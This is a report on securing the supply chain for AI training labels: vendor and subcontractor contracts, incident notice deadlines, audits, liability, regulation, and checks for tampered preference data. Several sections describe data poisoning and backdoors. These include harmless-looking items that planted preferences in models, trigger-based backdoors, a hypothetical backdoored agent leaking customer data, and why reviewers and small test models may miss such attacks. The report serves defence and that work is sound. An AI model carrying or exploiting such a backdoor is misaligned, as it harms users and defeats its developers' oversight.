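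## What can a contract demand of subcontractors, and can the developer enforce it?

A vendor can strongly influence what its certificates cover, but a developer can write its own requirements into the contract. Outsiders rarely see these contracts. American listed companies must file their most important contracts with the securities regulator, yet the filings do not seem to include any labelling contracts. The best public evidence is the standard terms that developers publish for all suppliers, such as OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), Google's *Information Protection Addendum* (2024) and Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026). Anthropic does not seem to have published an equivalent.

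OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated in October, comes closest to the subject because it lists data labelling among the services it covers. Some vendors also publish terms, including Sama, whose *Master Service Agreement* covers image annotation, and Appen (2022), which posted terms for labelling work on a British government marketplace. A large developer probably negotiates its own contract, which could be stricter or looser than any of these documents.

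### Approving subcontractors

An approval clause lets the developer find out who will handle its data and refuse firms it doesn't trust. Google requires vendors to get specific written approval before any subcontractor handles protected information. OpenAI's *Supplier Data Processing Addendum* (2023) instead gives general permission, provided the vendor announces each new subcontractor 30 days ahead. OpenAI may object for any reason, and may end the contract if the two sides can't resolve the objection. But the 2026 code requires approval for subcontractors that handle OpenAI's data.

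The preference-data contract that Lambert describes lasted about six weeks. With a 30-day notice period, a subcontractor announced on the first day could have worked for only about the last 12 days. A vendor that is short of annotators will be tempted to use a subcontractor without giving notice.

Microsoft's system may add to that temptation. Microsoft calls subcontractors a "high-risk factor", counts freelancers among them, and requires suppliers to disclose who they are and where they will process personal data. A supplier that keeps ordinary confidential data on its own systems can attest to its own compliance once a year. If it declares a subcontractor, it also needs an independent assessment or an ISO 27001 certificate. Suppliers report this information themselves, so one could avoid the expense of an assessment by not declaring its subcontractors.

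Approval also fails when the vendor doesn't know it has a subcontractor, as when a successful platform worker in Madagascar shares tasks with relatives. Vendors try to prevent this in their contracts with annotators. Moonvalley's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* and Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement* both forbid sharing an account without approval, in the same clause, and allow the company to cut off access immediately. The clause doesn't help the company detect sharing, and someone who rents out an account may risk little more than losing it.

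### Passing the duties down

A flow-down clause requires the vendor to impose its own duties on its subcontractors, so that it can't escape those duties by subcontracting the work. OpenAI asks for safeguards "at least as stringent" as its own. Google asks for the same restrictions and obligations. Microsoft, in wording that Schellman reproduces, asks for terms "no less protective".

The easiest way for a vendor to comply is to copy the developer's terms into its subcontract, whether or not the subcontractor can meet them. OpenAI's measures require door controls, escorted visitors and round-the-clock video surveillance at every location where anyone may store or access its data. An annotation centre could meet these requirements, but annotators working from home could not, so the parties must either agree an exception for them or sign terms that both know will not be met.

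OpenAI also bars suppliers from using people in comprehensively sanctioned territories, places under the strictest US travel warning, and regions in armed conflict. This rule would have excluded more than half of Humans in the Loop's workers in 2023, because they were in Syria. Like the country bans proposed at Scale AI, it mainly excludes people who are honest about where they live. OpenAI therefore requires identity checks and reserves the right to screen remote workers itself. These checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may use it later.

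OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) are much stricter. They apply to firms that provide professional services for OpenAI or on its behalf, and do not mention labelling. The firm must name everyone on the project 15 days before it starts, report staff changes within 24 hours and, unless OpenAI agrees otherwise, allow access only from devices the company manages. Nobody on the project may do similar work for another AI lab at the same time without OpenAI's permission. This last rule would make it harder for one dishonest annotator to reach several developers if it were applied to labelling. But the measures would also be expensive to apply, because crowdworkers often depend on combining small jobs from different clients, and a vendor with thousands of them might have to update its list every day.

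### Records and human authorship

Record-keeping clauses should let an investigator find out who made or changed an item. OpenAI's security measures require suppliers to log every administrator's action under a named person and to provide the logs on request. Its 2026 code also requires records "sufficient to establish provenance". A vendor could interpret that loosely, so it would be better for the contract to list the required fields, such as the annotator, the reviewer and the old value of every changed rating.

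Google specifies what goes into an access log, including the user, the time, the action and its object, but vendors need to keep these logs for only 90 days. If a batch arrived in January and the developer noticed strange behaviour in the trained model in June, the vendor might have deleted the logs.

When a contract ends, OpenAI may choose whether the supplier returns or deletes OpenAI's data. Deletion leaves less for a thief to steal, but it may also destroy the original ratings that an investigator would compare with the delivered file. A developer can ask the vendor to hand over the ratings and their history before deleting its copies.

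On human authorship, the 2026 code forbids suppliers from concealing which material an AI system generated, and requires OpenAI's approval for any AI tools they use on its work. This should deter a vendor from knowingly selling chatbot answers as human ones. But a vendor that never checks its annotators' work can't conceal chatbot answers it doesn't know about. An unqualified warranty that people wrote every item would cover that vendor too, because it would be in breach whether or not it knew. To enforce the warranty, the developer would have to prove that a chatbot wrote a particular answer, which is difficult when detectors are unreliable. The developer could instead require annotators to write in a tool that records their typing and blocks pasting, but this means closer surveillance, and an annotator could still retype an answer from a phone.

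### A breach that takes six days to report

OpenAI requires suppliers to give notice within 48 hours of becoming aware of an actual or suspected incident. Google allows 72 hours from discovery and counts only actual or reasonably certain incidents. Both definitions include unauthorised alteration, as does one in a Microsoft supplier agreement that expressly covers data held by subcontractors. All three definitions would therefore apply to an intruder who rewrote ratings, but probably not to an authorised annotator who rated dishonestly.

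Suppose every firm in a chain has promised the firm above it 48 hours' notice. On Monday morning, a small tier 3 firm discovers that somebody has used a former annotator's account to change ratings. Each firm waits until its deadline:

| When | Who learns of it | Hours since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Tier 3 | 0 |
| Wednesday, 9 a.m. | Tier 2 | 48 |
| Friday, 9 a.m. | Tier 1, the vendor | 96 |
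| Sunday, 9 a.m. | The developer | 144 |

The developer has waited six days without anyone breaking a contract. With Google's 72 hours at each tier, it would wait nine. If the vendor delivers weekly, another batch has probably arrived in the meantime. The notice period also starts only when somebody notices the intrusion, and Mercor's intruder had access for a week.

A flow-down clause doesn't stop notice periods from adding up across tiers, because a subcontractor can match the vendor's terms by promising the same 48 hours' notice. The developer could insist on 16 hours at each of three tiers, for a total of 48. Better still, it could require any firm that discovers an incident to tell the developer and every firm in between at the same time. This takes only an email, but vendors that keep their subcontractors secret would have to reveal them.

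Google's addendum defines "You" to include the vendor's subcontractors, so the 72 hours arguably start when a subcontractor makes the discovery. The vendor could then breach the contract before it had heard about the discovery. This strengthens Google's claim against the vendor, but Google would not find out any sooner.

The developer usually can't sue a tier 3 firm (a subcontractor's subcontractor) unless that firm's contract gives it the right to. A contract generally binds only the firms that made it, although many legal systems allow them to give an outsider the right to enforce it. Without that right, the developer has to claim against the vendor. OpenAI's addendum, for example, makes the vendor fully liable for what its subcontractors do with OpenAI's data. The vendor can then claim against tier 2, and tier 2 against tier 3. Each may decide that suing a small firm abroad would cost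 more than it could recover, and the vendor may not want a court to examine how well it supervised the work.

The developer could enforce its requirements more directly by approving only subcontractors that sign a short undertaking to it. It could also take reports from annotators. OpenAI's code requires reporting channels for subcontracted and platform workers, and forbids suppliers to discourage anyone from contacting OpenAI directly. But annotators who know their client only by a code name won't know that they can use OpenAI's hotline.

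Confidentiality terms can also keep other developers from learning of a breach. Without OpenAI's consent, a supplier may tell another customer about a breach only if it involves that customer's information, and may not reveal OpenAI's involvement. If an intruder altered only OpenAI's data, the vendor's other clients might therefore never hear about the weakness the intruder used.

### What an audit can examine

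OpenAI's security measures allow it to review a supplier's records and facilities on reasonable notice, during the contract and for a year afterwards. Its data processing addendum allows an audit only when a law or regulator requires one, or when OpenAI reasonably believes the supplier is breaking the contract. OpenAI must normally give ten business days' notice, but it can skip this if it suspects a data breach. The addendum prevails where the documents conflict, so a supplier might use it to resist a routine visit. Ten business days is long enough for a supplier to close old accounts and brief its staff, but probably not to fabricate a year of consistent logs.

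Google may audit a supplier's protection of personal information once a year, and may accept a recent certificate instead. It has much stronger powers when at least 15 of the supplier's people use Google's systems from the supplier's own premises. Those people must work in a closed room without phones, and Google may make random inspections. Annotators who work at home would probably fall outside these rules. Inspecting them would mean entering private homes, and even an annotator who agreed to an inspection could not prove who had used the account the week before.

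When several developers share a vendor's platform, an auditor with full access to the database could see the prompts of rival developers. The vendor therefore has good reason to restrict the auditor's access, but doing so might hide evidence of tampering. An independent auditor could examine the whole database and report to each client only what concerned its own data.

Most audits also examine procedures rather than labels. Microsoft's *SSPA Independent Assessment Report Template (v12 DPR)* (2026) lists 63 requirements, of which six concern subcontractors and one concerns data integrity. The assessor checks whether the supplier's own answers are accurate. The supplier must correct any failures before submitting the result, so Microsoft may not learn about them. The template does not require the assessor to judge whether a rating was honest. To check that, the developer would need qualified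 people to rate a sample again, which they could do without a site visit.

### Hidden subcontracting in the clothing trade

There seem to be no public figures on how often data vendors use subcontractors without permission, but there are some for clothing. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, covers 32,477 orders that a middleman placed with 226 factories in developing countries. The middleman kept a list of factories that had passed a building inspection, but suppliers sent 36.4 per cent of the orders to factories not on the list, without telling the buyers.

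Inspections of the approved buildings, perhaps once a year, could not show where a particular order had gone. The figures came from separate quality checks on each order during production, for which the middleman's staff learned from the supplier where the work was and went there. Suppliers had little reason to lie, because the middleman did not punish them or tell them it was keeping a record. They would probably have been less open if they could have lost the contract by answering truthfully. Caro and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Plambeck and Taylor in which more auditing can lead suppliers to put effort into hiding subcontractors instead of avoiding them.

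*Four Myths About Unauthorized Subcontracting* (2021), a shorter article by the same researchers, reports that 57 per cent of the factories never did this and 11 per cent always did. Industry insiders described the worst offenders as "mock factories", which pass audits but make nothing. A labelling vendor could similarly show visitors a tidy office while a much larger informal workforce does the labelling.

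Lack of capacity mattered more than price in whether factories diverted orders. A factory that had diverted one order was almost twice as likely to divert the next, whereas a price 25 per cent below normal raised the likelihood by only 9 per cent. Staff shortages also lead firms in Madagascar's data industry to divert work, so a developer should be suspicious when a vendor accepts a sudden large order without difficulty.

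Caro and colleagues could also predict, with more than 82 per cent accuracy, whether a factory would divert an order. Guessing "no" every time would have been right for about 64 per cent of all the orders, so the model was useful but less impressive than it first sounds.

These were mostly mass-market clothes for lesser-known brands, and the rate for data vendors may be quite different. Data is easier to pass on than cloth, since nobody has to load a lorry. But the comparison does suggest that auditors should follow the work instead of visiting the supplier's best building. Suppose a vendor secretly passes a tenth of its items to another firm. If the developer picks 20 delivered items at random and asks to speak to the person who made each one, the chance that at least one of them came from the hidden firm is

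1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The developer would still have to recognise an impostor, perhaps by asking why the person preferred one answer to the other.

### Who pays for a compromised model?

Contracts commonly limit what a supplier must pay if something goes wrong, often to one year's fees or a multiple of them. The limits in large labelling contracts are secret. OpenAI's security measures require a supplier to reimburse certain costs if it caused an incident by breaking them, but only up to the limit in the main agreement. The examples given are notices to affected people, call centres and credit monitoring, which are the costs of leaking personal data. Retraining a model isn't among them, although the parties could agree to include it. Google's terms for outsourcing sites are broader and cover direct losses, investigation and sometimes the cost of moving to another supplier.

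Suppose a vendor receives $500,000 for a dataset, pays a subcontractor $150,000 for part of it, and the subcontractor pays a tier 3 firm $20,000. Each firm's liability stops at the fee it received. Tampered data from tier 3 then costs the developer $1 million in investigation, $5 million in repeated training and $20 million in lost sales while it withdraws a product. These figures are only illustrative. Even if every claim succeeds in full, the $26 million loss ends up like this:

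| Firm | Share of the loss after all claims |
|---|---|
| Developer | $25,500,000 |
| Tier 1, the vendor | $350,000 |
| Tier 2 | $130,000 |
| Tier 3 | $20,000 |

The developer bears 98 per cent of the loss, while the firm best placed to prevent it bears less than 0.1 per cent. In practice, the developer could bear even more, because many contracts exclude lost sales and the developer would have to prove that tier 3's data caused the damage.

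Removing the cap would be unrealistic for most vendors. If a fifth of the $500,000 is profit, the vendor would need the profit from 260 such contracts to cover the loss. A large company such as Mercor could pay more, but a small subcontractor would go bankrupt before compensating anyone. A reasonable compromise would be a much higher cap for failures within the vendor's control, such as using an undisclosed subcontractor or reporting a known breach late.

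### Vendors' objections and the right to leave

Vendors have reasonable objections to many of these clauses. A vendor may fear that the developer will hire a named subcontractor directly, but the contract can ban this for a time. A list of annotators contains personal information that somebody could steal, but the vendor could give the developer a code for each annotator and leave the real names with a trusted third party. Keeping subcontractors secret may also be less essential than vendors suggest, since Google's terms require suppliers to publish a list of subcontractors with access to Google's protected information.

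Cost is a stronger objection to auditing every subcontractor. If a vendor uses ten subcontractors and a visit to each costs $15,000, auditing them all would add 30 per cent to the cost of a $500,000 contract. If five clients split the bill, each would pay $30,000, or 6 per cent of a contract that size. But they would have to agree on what to examine and accept that their competitors would know they used the same vendor.

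A dissatisfied developer can also stop sending work, which is quicker than suing. Google may suspend a supplier's access to its data immediately if it reasonably decides that the supplier is breaking the terms, and may end the agreement if the supplier doesn't correct a serious failure within a reasonable time. These steps protect future batches but do nothing about data the developer has already used.

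A threat to leave a vendor is less credible when the developer has few alternatives, and a lack of alternatives may be why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed with Mercor after its breach. A right to suspend one subcontractor or one group of annotators would be easier to use, because the rest of the project could continue. Large developers can probably negotiate such a right, but a start-up buying a single small batch will more often have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

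## What do laws and official guidance require of the labelling chain?

A law that made vendors name their subcontractors and report tampering would give some protection even to a start-up that has to accept a vendor's standard terms. Several laws impose similar duties, but mainly to protect other things, such as privacy or defence secrets. Whether they help protect labels depends on what the data contains and who buys the finished model.

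### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when the labelled items contain information about identifiable people, as real users' chats often do. The developer is then usually the "controller", which decides what the data is for, and the vendor is a "processor", which follows the developer's instructions. Under Article 28, the vendor needs the developer's written authorisation to use a subcontractor. If the authorisation is general, the vendor must tell the developer about any change of subcontractor so that it can object, as in OpenAI's 30-day notice rule. The vendor must also pass its data protection duties to the subcontractor, and remains liable if the subcontractor breaks them.

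In October 2024, the EDPB, the board of the EU's data protection regulators, said the developer should always have the name, address and contact person of every firm in the chain, however low the risk. Hogan Lovells' *EDPB opinion on controller accountability in sub-processing chains* explains that it was previously unclear whether vendors had to disclose only their own subcontractors or everyone further down too. According to IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*, the developer must also check that each firm can meet its obligations, though it may check less thoroughly when the risk is low.

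This opinion comes closest to setting a general duty to map a labelling chain. It interprets the law rather than adding to it, but the regulators who adopted it also enforce the GDPR. It covers firms but not their staff. An annotator on a subcontractor's payroll is not a sub-processor, so a developer could have a complete list of firms without knowing who rated any of the items. A freelancer might count as a sub-processor, which would make the duty hard to meet for a platform with hundreds of thousands of freelancers.

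The duty also does not apply if the developer removes all personal information before sending the items out, as NVIDIA did with its preference data. This filtering is good for users' privacy, but it removes a legal reason to find out who the vendor's subcontractors are.

Article 28 of the GDPR does not address whether labels have been falsified. The GDPR does treat unauthorised alteration of personal data as a breach, and a rating stored under an annotator's name is arguably personal data about that annotator. But the duty to notify a regulator depends on the risk to people, and an intruder who reversed 1,500 ratings might seriously damage a model while doing almost no harm to the annotators.

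Privacy law may limit how closely a vendor can vet its workers. In October 2026 the campaign group noyb filed complaints about tracking and face checks on Scale AI's Outlier platform (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). The complaints are still only allegations.

### Training data for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act mentions labelling directly. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires the developer of such a system to manage its training data properly, including its origin, annotation and labelling. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to cover, where relevant, the data's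 provenance and the labelling procedures.

A developer could probably satisfy these rules by recording that a certain vendor labelled the data in March, using written guidelines and three annotators per item. Neither text requires a list of subcontractors or annotators.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data. This is the most direct legal requirement on data poisoning, but "where appropriate" is open to interpretation. A developer that checked purchased data less carefully than web data might still believe it had complied.

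None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

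A developer planning to launch a system in 2028 has reason to act now, because data it buys this year may end up in that system, and the vendor may be unable to reconstruct two years later how its annotators worked.

The same regulation strengthened a rule on suppliers. A company that supplies services or components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the developer what information, access and help it will provide, so that the developer can comply with the Act. Once this rule applies, breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Labelling arguably counts as such a service, because one of the Act's recitals (its explanatory notes) mentions suppliers that contribute to training a model. If it does, a small developer could cite the law when asking a vendor for labelling records. But the rule does not require the vendor to sign a similar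 agreement with its own subcontractors. The Commission must issue guidelines on this part of the Act, and these could clarify whether labelling is included.

### General-purpose models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mainly make general-purpose models, which are covered by separate rules. Those rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the July amendments did not delay them.

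Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), they keep documentation until ten years after a model's release and give it to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for general-purpose AI models, on request. The *Model Documentation Form* has a field for how the developer obtained and selected its data, including "methods and resources used to annotate data". The recommended length for this field is 300 words, and the answer must also cover synthetic data and the rights to data from third parties. The form has no field for the names of labelling firms.

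Companies that build on the model do not automatically receive even those 300 words, because the annotation field is for regulators only. For example, a recruitment firm that trains a general-purpose model further and sells it as a tool for screening applicants will have duties under Article 10. The firm may ask the developer for further information it needs to comply, and the developer should normally reply within 14 days. It is doubtful whether the names of tier 2 labelling firms would qualify. *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, from the ODI, a British non-profit that works on data policy, calls for traceable data supply chains that include the human labour.

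Developers of the most advanced models also have security duties. The European Commission's *Recital 115* suggests that securing data sets could help, but recitals do not create obligations. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes the code's security requirements as measures against unauthorised release, access and theft, but somebody can alter ratings at a vendor without access to the model.

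Under *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer has two days to report that its model led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The time runs from when the developer first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

All these deadlines depend on what the model has caused. A developer that found a backdoor during testing and removed it would apparently have nothing to report, even if a subcontractor had planted it on purpose.

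Suppose instead that the backdoor went unnoticed and a shop's AI agent began sending customers' details to an attacker. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have five days to make an initial report. It could submit its root-cause analysis up to 60 days after resolving the incident. By then, the vendor might have deleted its access logs from the week someone changed the labels.

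The July amendments let the AI Office order companies that make, sell or use AI systems to preserve data and documents. The power does not cover their labelling vendors, and the Office would first have to know there was something to investigate.

California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report tampering with a model's weights if it results in death or injury, but does not list tampering with training data as a reportable incident.

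### Banks and defence contractors

Financial and defence rules go much further down the supply chain. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, the register must also list the subcontractors that the service really depends on and number each one by its place in the chain. Supervisors can use these registers to see whether many banks rely on the same small firm. A similar register for AI data would show whether competing developers unknowingly share a subcontractor.

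European supervisors drafted a requirement for financial firms to monitor the entire subcontracting chain, but the Commission rejected it in January 2025 as beyond the supervisors' powers. The final rules still require firms to assess the risks of subcontracting and secure a right to object to important changes. They might apply to a bank that buys labels for a fraud detector, but not to an ordinary AI developer.

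Under a clause used in American defence contracts, a contractor that holds certain sensitive but unclassified defence information must protect it to a set standard and report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours. The contractor must include the same clause in its contract with any subcontractor that will handle the information. The subcontractor must report incidents directly to the department and give the report number to the firm that hired it.

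Reporting directly to the department would cut the six-day wait in the earlier three-tier example to three days. The reporting firm must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days. The clause covers unauthorised changes as well as theft, so an intruder who altered labels would trigger it if the labels were protected defence information, which preference data for a commercial chatbot is not.

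Congress has begun to write rules specifically for AI. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the defence department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, including data poisoning, and the department must then make its contractors follow it. Congress set no deadline for the framework, but it required a progress report by mid-June 2026. It also told the department to weigh the framework's benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

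Section 1513 applies to companies that have an agreement with the department and does not mention subcontractors. Appen, which has sold language data directly to military agencies, might have to follow the framework for those sales, but not when it sells labels to an AI company that supplies the military. The framework could still cover lower-tier suppliers, because it must build on the department's cybersecurity certification scheme as far as possible, and LexBlog reports that this scheme is expected to cover the whole defence industry.

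The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June 2026, would create a much clearer duty to report. Companies that supply frontier models to the department would have 72 hours to report poisoned or altered training data, even if it had caused no harm. They would also have to report a compromise in their data supply chain that could reasonably affect the model. But the 72 hours would start only when the developer discovered the problem. If news of it took six days to pass up through three tiers to the developer, the department might not hear until nine days after the problem was first noticed.

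### Voluntary guidance

The most specific official advice on provenance is non-binding guidance on securing AI data, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency and its partners in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies recommend using trusted sources, tracing where data came from, and recording changes in a signed log that nobody can rewrite. They also recommend digital signatures, which reveal whether anyone has altered a file since its owner signed it. A signature would reveal tampering on the way to the developer, but not changes a vendor's administrator made to the labels before signing the file.

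NIST, the American standards agency, covers suppliers and training data in separate documents. Its general supply-chain guidance, SP 800-161, advises organisations to have their main contractors pass security requirements on to relevant lower tiers, but it covers technology products and services rather than human judgements. Its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI recommends checking training data for poisoning and tampering before use, and tracking the data's provenance "when known". A developer whose vendor keeps its subcontractors secret could therefore follow that advice while tracing the data only as far as the vendor, at tier 1.

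The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) also lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software. It is voluntary too, though the government intends it to form the basis of a global standard.

In April 2025, China issued a final standard on the safety of annotation for generative AI and another on training data. Both are recommended standards rather than laws. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*, the standard on training data calls for each dataset's source and the names of organisations, among other details. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*, a translation of the draft annotation standard by the American research centre CSET, notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring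 criticism of Communist Party rule. A vendor that follows the standard could therefore deliver labels that are well documented but politically slanted.

### Who must map the chain or report tampering?

| Rules | Must the buyer know its tier 2 and tier 3 firms? | Must anyone report tampered labels to the authorities? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if they handle personal data; it need not know their individual employees | Only if the tampering affects personal data and puts people at risk |
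| AI Act, high-risk systems | No, but it must document the data's origin and labelling | Only if the system causes serious harm |
| AI Act and code, general-purpose models | No | Only if the model contributes to a serious incident |
| EU financial rules | Yes, for important technology services to financial firms | Only if it causes a major incident at a financial firm |
| Existing US defence clauses | Not by name, but each firm must bind the one below it | Yes, if the labels are protected defence information |
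| Section 1513 | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |
| Senate bill | No | Yes, if it becomes law and the developer supplies a frontier model to the Defense Department |

For ordinary preference data without personal information, these rules do not require a developer to know who its vendor's subcontractors or workers are. No general rule requires it to name individual annotators either. A developer that finds tampering before the model causes harm can usually handle it privately, so it has good reason to look early.

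## What can a developer do without relying on the vendor's word?

The simplest way to look for tampered data is to pick some delivered items at random and have a trusted expert read them. Suppose q is the share of bad items, r is the chance that the expert recognises one, and n is the number of items the expert reads. The chance of catching at least one bad item is

1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

If 0.5 per cent of the items are bad and the expert recognises all of them, reading 600 items gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If the expert recognises only one bad item in ten, the chance falls to 26 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, the expert would have to read about 6,000 items. At ten minutes each, that is 1,000 hours instead of 100.

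The formula only holds if the developer picks the items at random. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about China's data vendors, describes a Beijing developer's order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming items at 50 yuan each. Two tiers of middlemen each took a share, and students did the work for 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. Large developers can usually check only 3 to 5 per cent of a delivery, so subcontractors polish the first 5 per cent and use scripts to fill in the rest. Checking 20 items picked at random from the whole delivery would almost certainly expose this, because about 19 of them would come from the scripted part.

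Checking a fixed percentage also protects large deliveries better than small ones. If 0.5 per cent of the items are bad and easy to recognise, checking 3 per cent of a 100,000-item delivery is almost certain to catch at least one, while checking 3 per cent of a 5,000-item delivery has only a 53 per cent chance of doing so.

### Why a bad item can look harmless

The value of r is close to 1 for gibberish or script-written padding, but it can be close to zero for a backdoor or a hidden slant, because each item may be competent work. A flipped preference between two decent answers looks like an honest difference of opinion.

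*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which describes the experiment that made models pro-British, gives some of the clearest examples of training items that look harmless. One was a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the answer "59°". Another was the question "What is an API?", with the answer "A software intermediary." A reviewer would have no reason to object to either answer, yet training on thousands like them changed what the model said about Britain. The items looked harmless to the researchers, although they did not formally test human reviewers.

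A developer can estimate r, the share of tampered items that reviewers find, by tampering with some items itself, mixing them in with the items under review and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 5 out of 50, r is about 0.1 for that kind of tampering. It may be lower for a kind the developer hasn't thought of.

Reviewers will also wrongly flag some honestly labelled items. If they do so 2 per cent of the time, a sample of 600 produces about 12 false alarms alongside at most three real cases. Someone has to investigate all of them, and a busy team may put the real ones down to carelessness as well.

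### Test items the vendor can't recognise

Hidden test questions are a stronger check if the developer writes them, makes them look like the other questions and keeps the answers to itself. Suppose careful annotators get 95 per cent of them right. If a subcontractor has people rate only a twentieth of the pairs and chooses at random on the others, it will score about 52 per cent, and just 50 test questions would be enough to show the difference.

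But test items won't catch an annotator who works honestly except when a trigger or a particular subject appears. They also become less reliable with reuse, since annotators compare notes in online groups and may notice repeated questions. The developer should therefore retire each item after a few uses. The method also only suits work that has a known answer, such as comparing two chatbot replies when one is plainly wrong. It can't check a new rubric written by a lawyer, for example, because there is no answer key.

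A similar method can help trace theft. If the developer gives each vendor a few unique, invented items and one of them later turns up for sale, the developer knows whose copy leaked, but not whether the thief also changed anything.

Hidden test items also work only if the developer's own staff keep them secret. Huxiu reports that some Chinese vendors privately promise shares or a cut of the revenue to people who influence a developer's purchases. Someone who has been promised this could leak the test items to the vendor or overlook a bad score. OWASP recommends that different people write, review and release the data used for human feedback. A developer could likewise separate the people who choose vendors from those who test them.

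### Keeping the files away from the vendor

If annotators log in to software that the developer runs, the vendor never needs to hold the dataset. Microsoft has hosted a platform of this general kind, UHRS, for years, and Mercor says many of its customers use their own platforms. Few other developers have published how they arrange this.

Such a platform stops a vendor's engineer from rewriting finished ratings. It also lets the developer assign work at random, so a dishonest manager can't send particular items to particular people.

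The vendor still recruits and briefs the annotators, who can still photograph their screens, share accounts or rate dishonestly. The developer's own administrators take over the powers that the vendor's engineers had, and a single break-in could now expose the work of every vendor on the platform.

OWASP suggests keeping external data in a separate, restricted area and watching for suspicious changes, such as those made outside office hours. The office-hours check would be of little use when annotators live in dozens of countries, because some of them are likely to be working at any hour.

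When a vendor insists on using its own systems, the developer can issue narrow, short-lived access keys. A key might let the vendor fetch that day's items and upload new results, but not read or overwrite earlier ones, and expire after eight hours. The intruder at Mercor had access for a week, so a key like this stolen on the first day would have been useless for most of that time.

Even a key that expires after eight hours may last too long. When hackers compromised LiteLLM for the second time, in October 2026, they were trying stolen credentials within four and a half hours of the malicious release. Short-lived keys also do little against an intruder who remains inside the vendor's systems and can copy each new key as it arrives.

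### Comparing one vendor with another

A developer can send some of the same tasks to two vendors without telling either of them. Suppose earlier batches show that two honest vendors agree on 80 per cent of preference pairs. If one of them starts reversing a tenth of its answers, agreement drops to

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 74 per cent

With 1,000 shared pairs, a fall of six percentage points is far too large to be chance. But if the vendor reverses only 0.5 per cent of its answers, agreement drops by 0.3 points, which is too little to notice. The comparison is therefore good at detecting sabotage but would probably miss a backdoor. It could detect a slant if the developer measures agreement separately for each subject and has enough shared pairs on each.

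When two vendors' answers disagree, the developer needs a third opinion, preferably from its own experts, to tell which is wrong. The vendors may also disagree for innocent reasons, as Scale AI's and Translated's annotators did on NVIDIA's project. If both vendors pass the work to the same subcontractor, their answers may match even when they have been tampered with.

#### Small test models

The developer can compare the effects of vendors' labels on a model instead of comparing the labels themselves. It trains one small model on all the data and, for each vendor, another on everything except that vendor's share, a method called ablation. With five vendors, this takes six training runs.

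Huxiu reports that Chinese developers now test vendors one by one in this way and permanently drop those whose data doesn't help. Developers often judge a batch by eye or by training a very small model on it, and the same batch may pass at one company but fail at another.

These tests also measure usefulness. Wu and colleagues built poisoned datasets that raised benchmark scores, so a vendor selling them would pass. To look for tampering, the developer has to compare how the test models behave.

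Draganov and colleagues did something close to this by asking their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was. An AI judge flagged a problem in every test of a model with a planted preference for Ronald Reagan, and in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger.

A developer can train a test model on a single vendor's data, which makes any slant in that data easier to detect. In Phantom Transfer, the effect of poisoned data depended on its share of the training set rather than the amount, and 2,000 poisoned items out of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. A vendor that supplies 5 per cent of the final mixture would supply all of its test model's data, so any slant would be much less diluted.

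The size of the test model matters too. Draganov and colleagues tried to plant a fondness for each of 30 public figures in models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and they succeeded more often with the larger models. A developer who tests on a tiny model to save money could therefore miss a slant that appears in the full-sized one.

For a backdoor, the developer has to find the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) presents a benchmark in which testers try to recover the trigger from a poisoned model without access to its training data, and it evaluates four methods. A developer checking a vendor has an advantage over those testers because it can also search the delivered data for phrases to try.

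#### A trial period for new vendors

A developer can start a new vendor on a trial that uses public prompts, and keep the resulting labels out of training. The trial keeps out vendors that are incompetent or that cheat early, and it limits what a thief could steal in the first few weeks.

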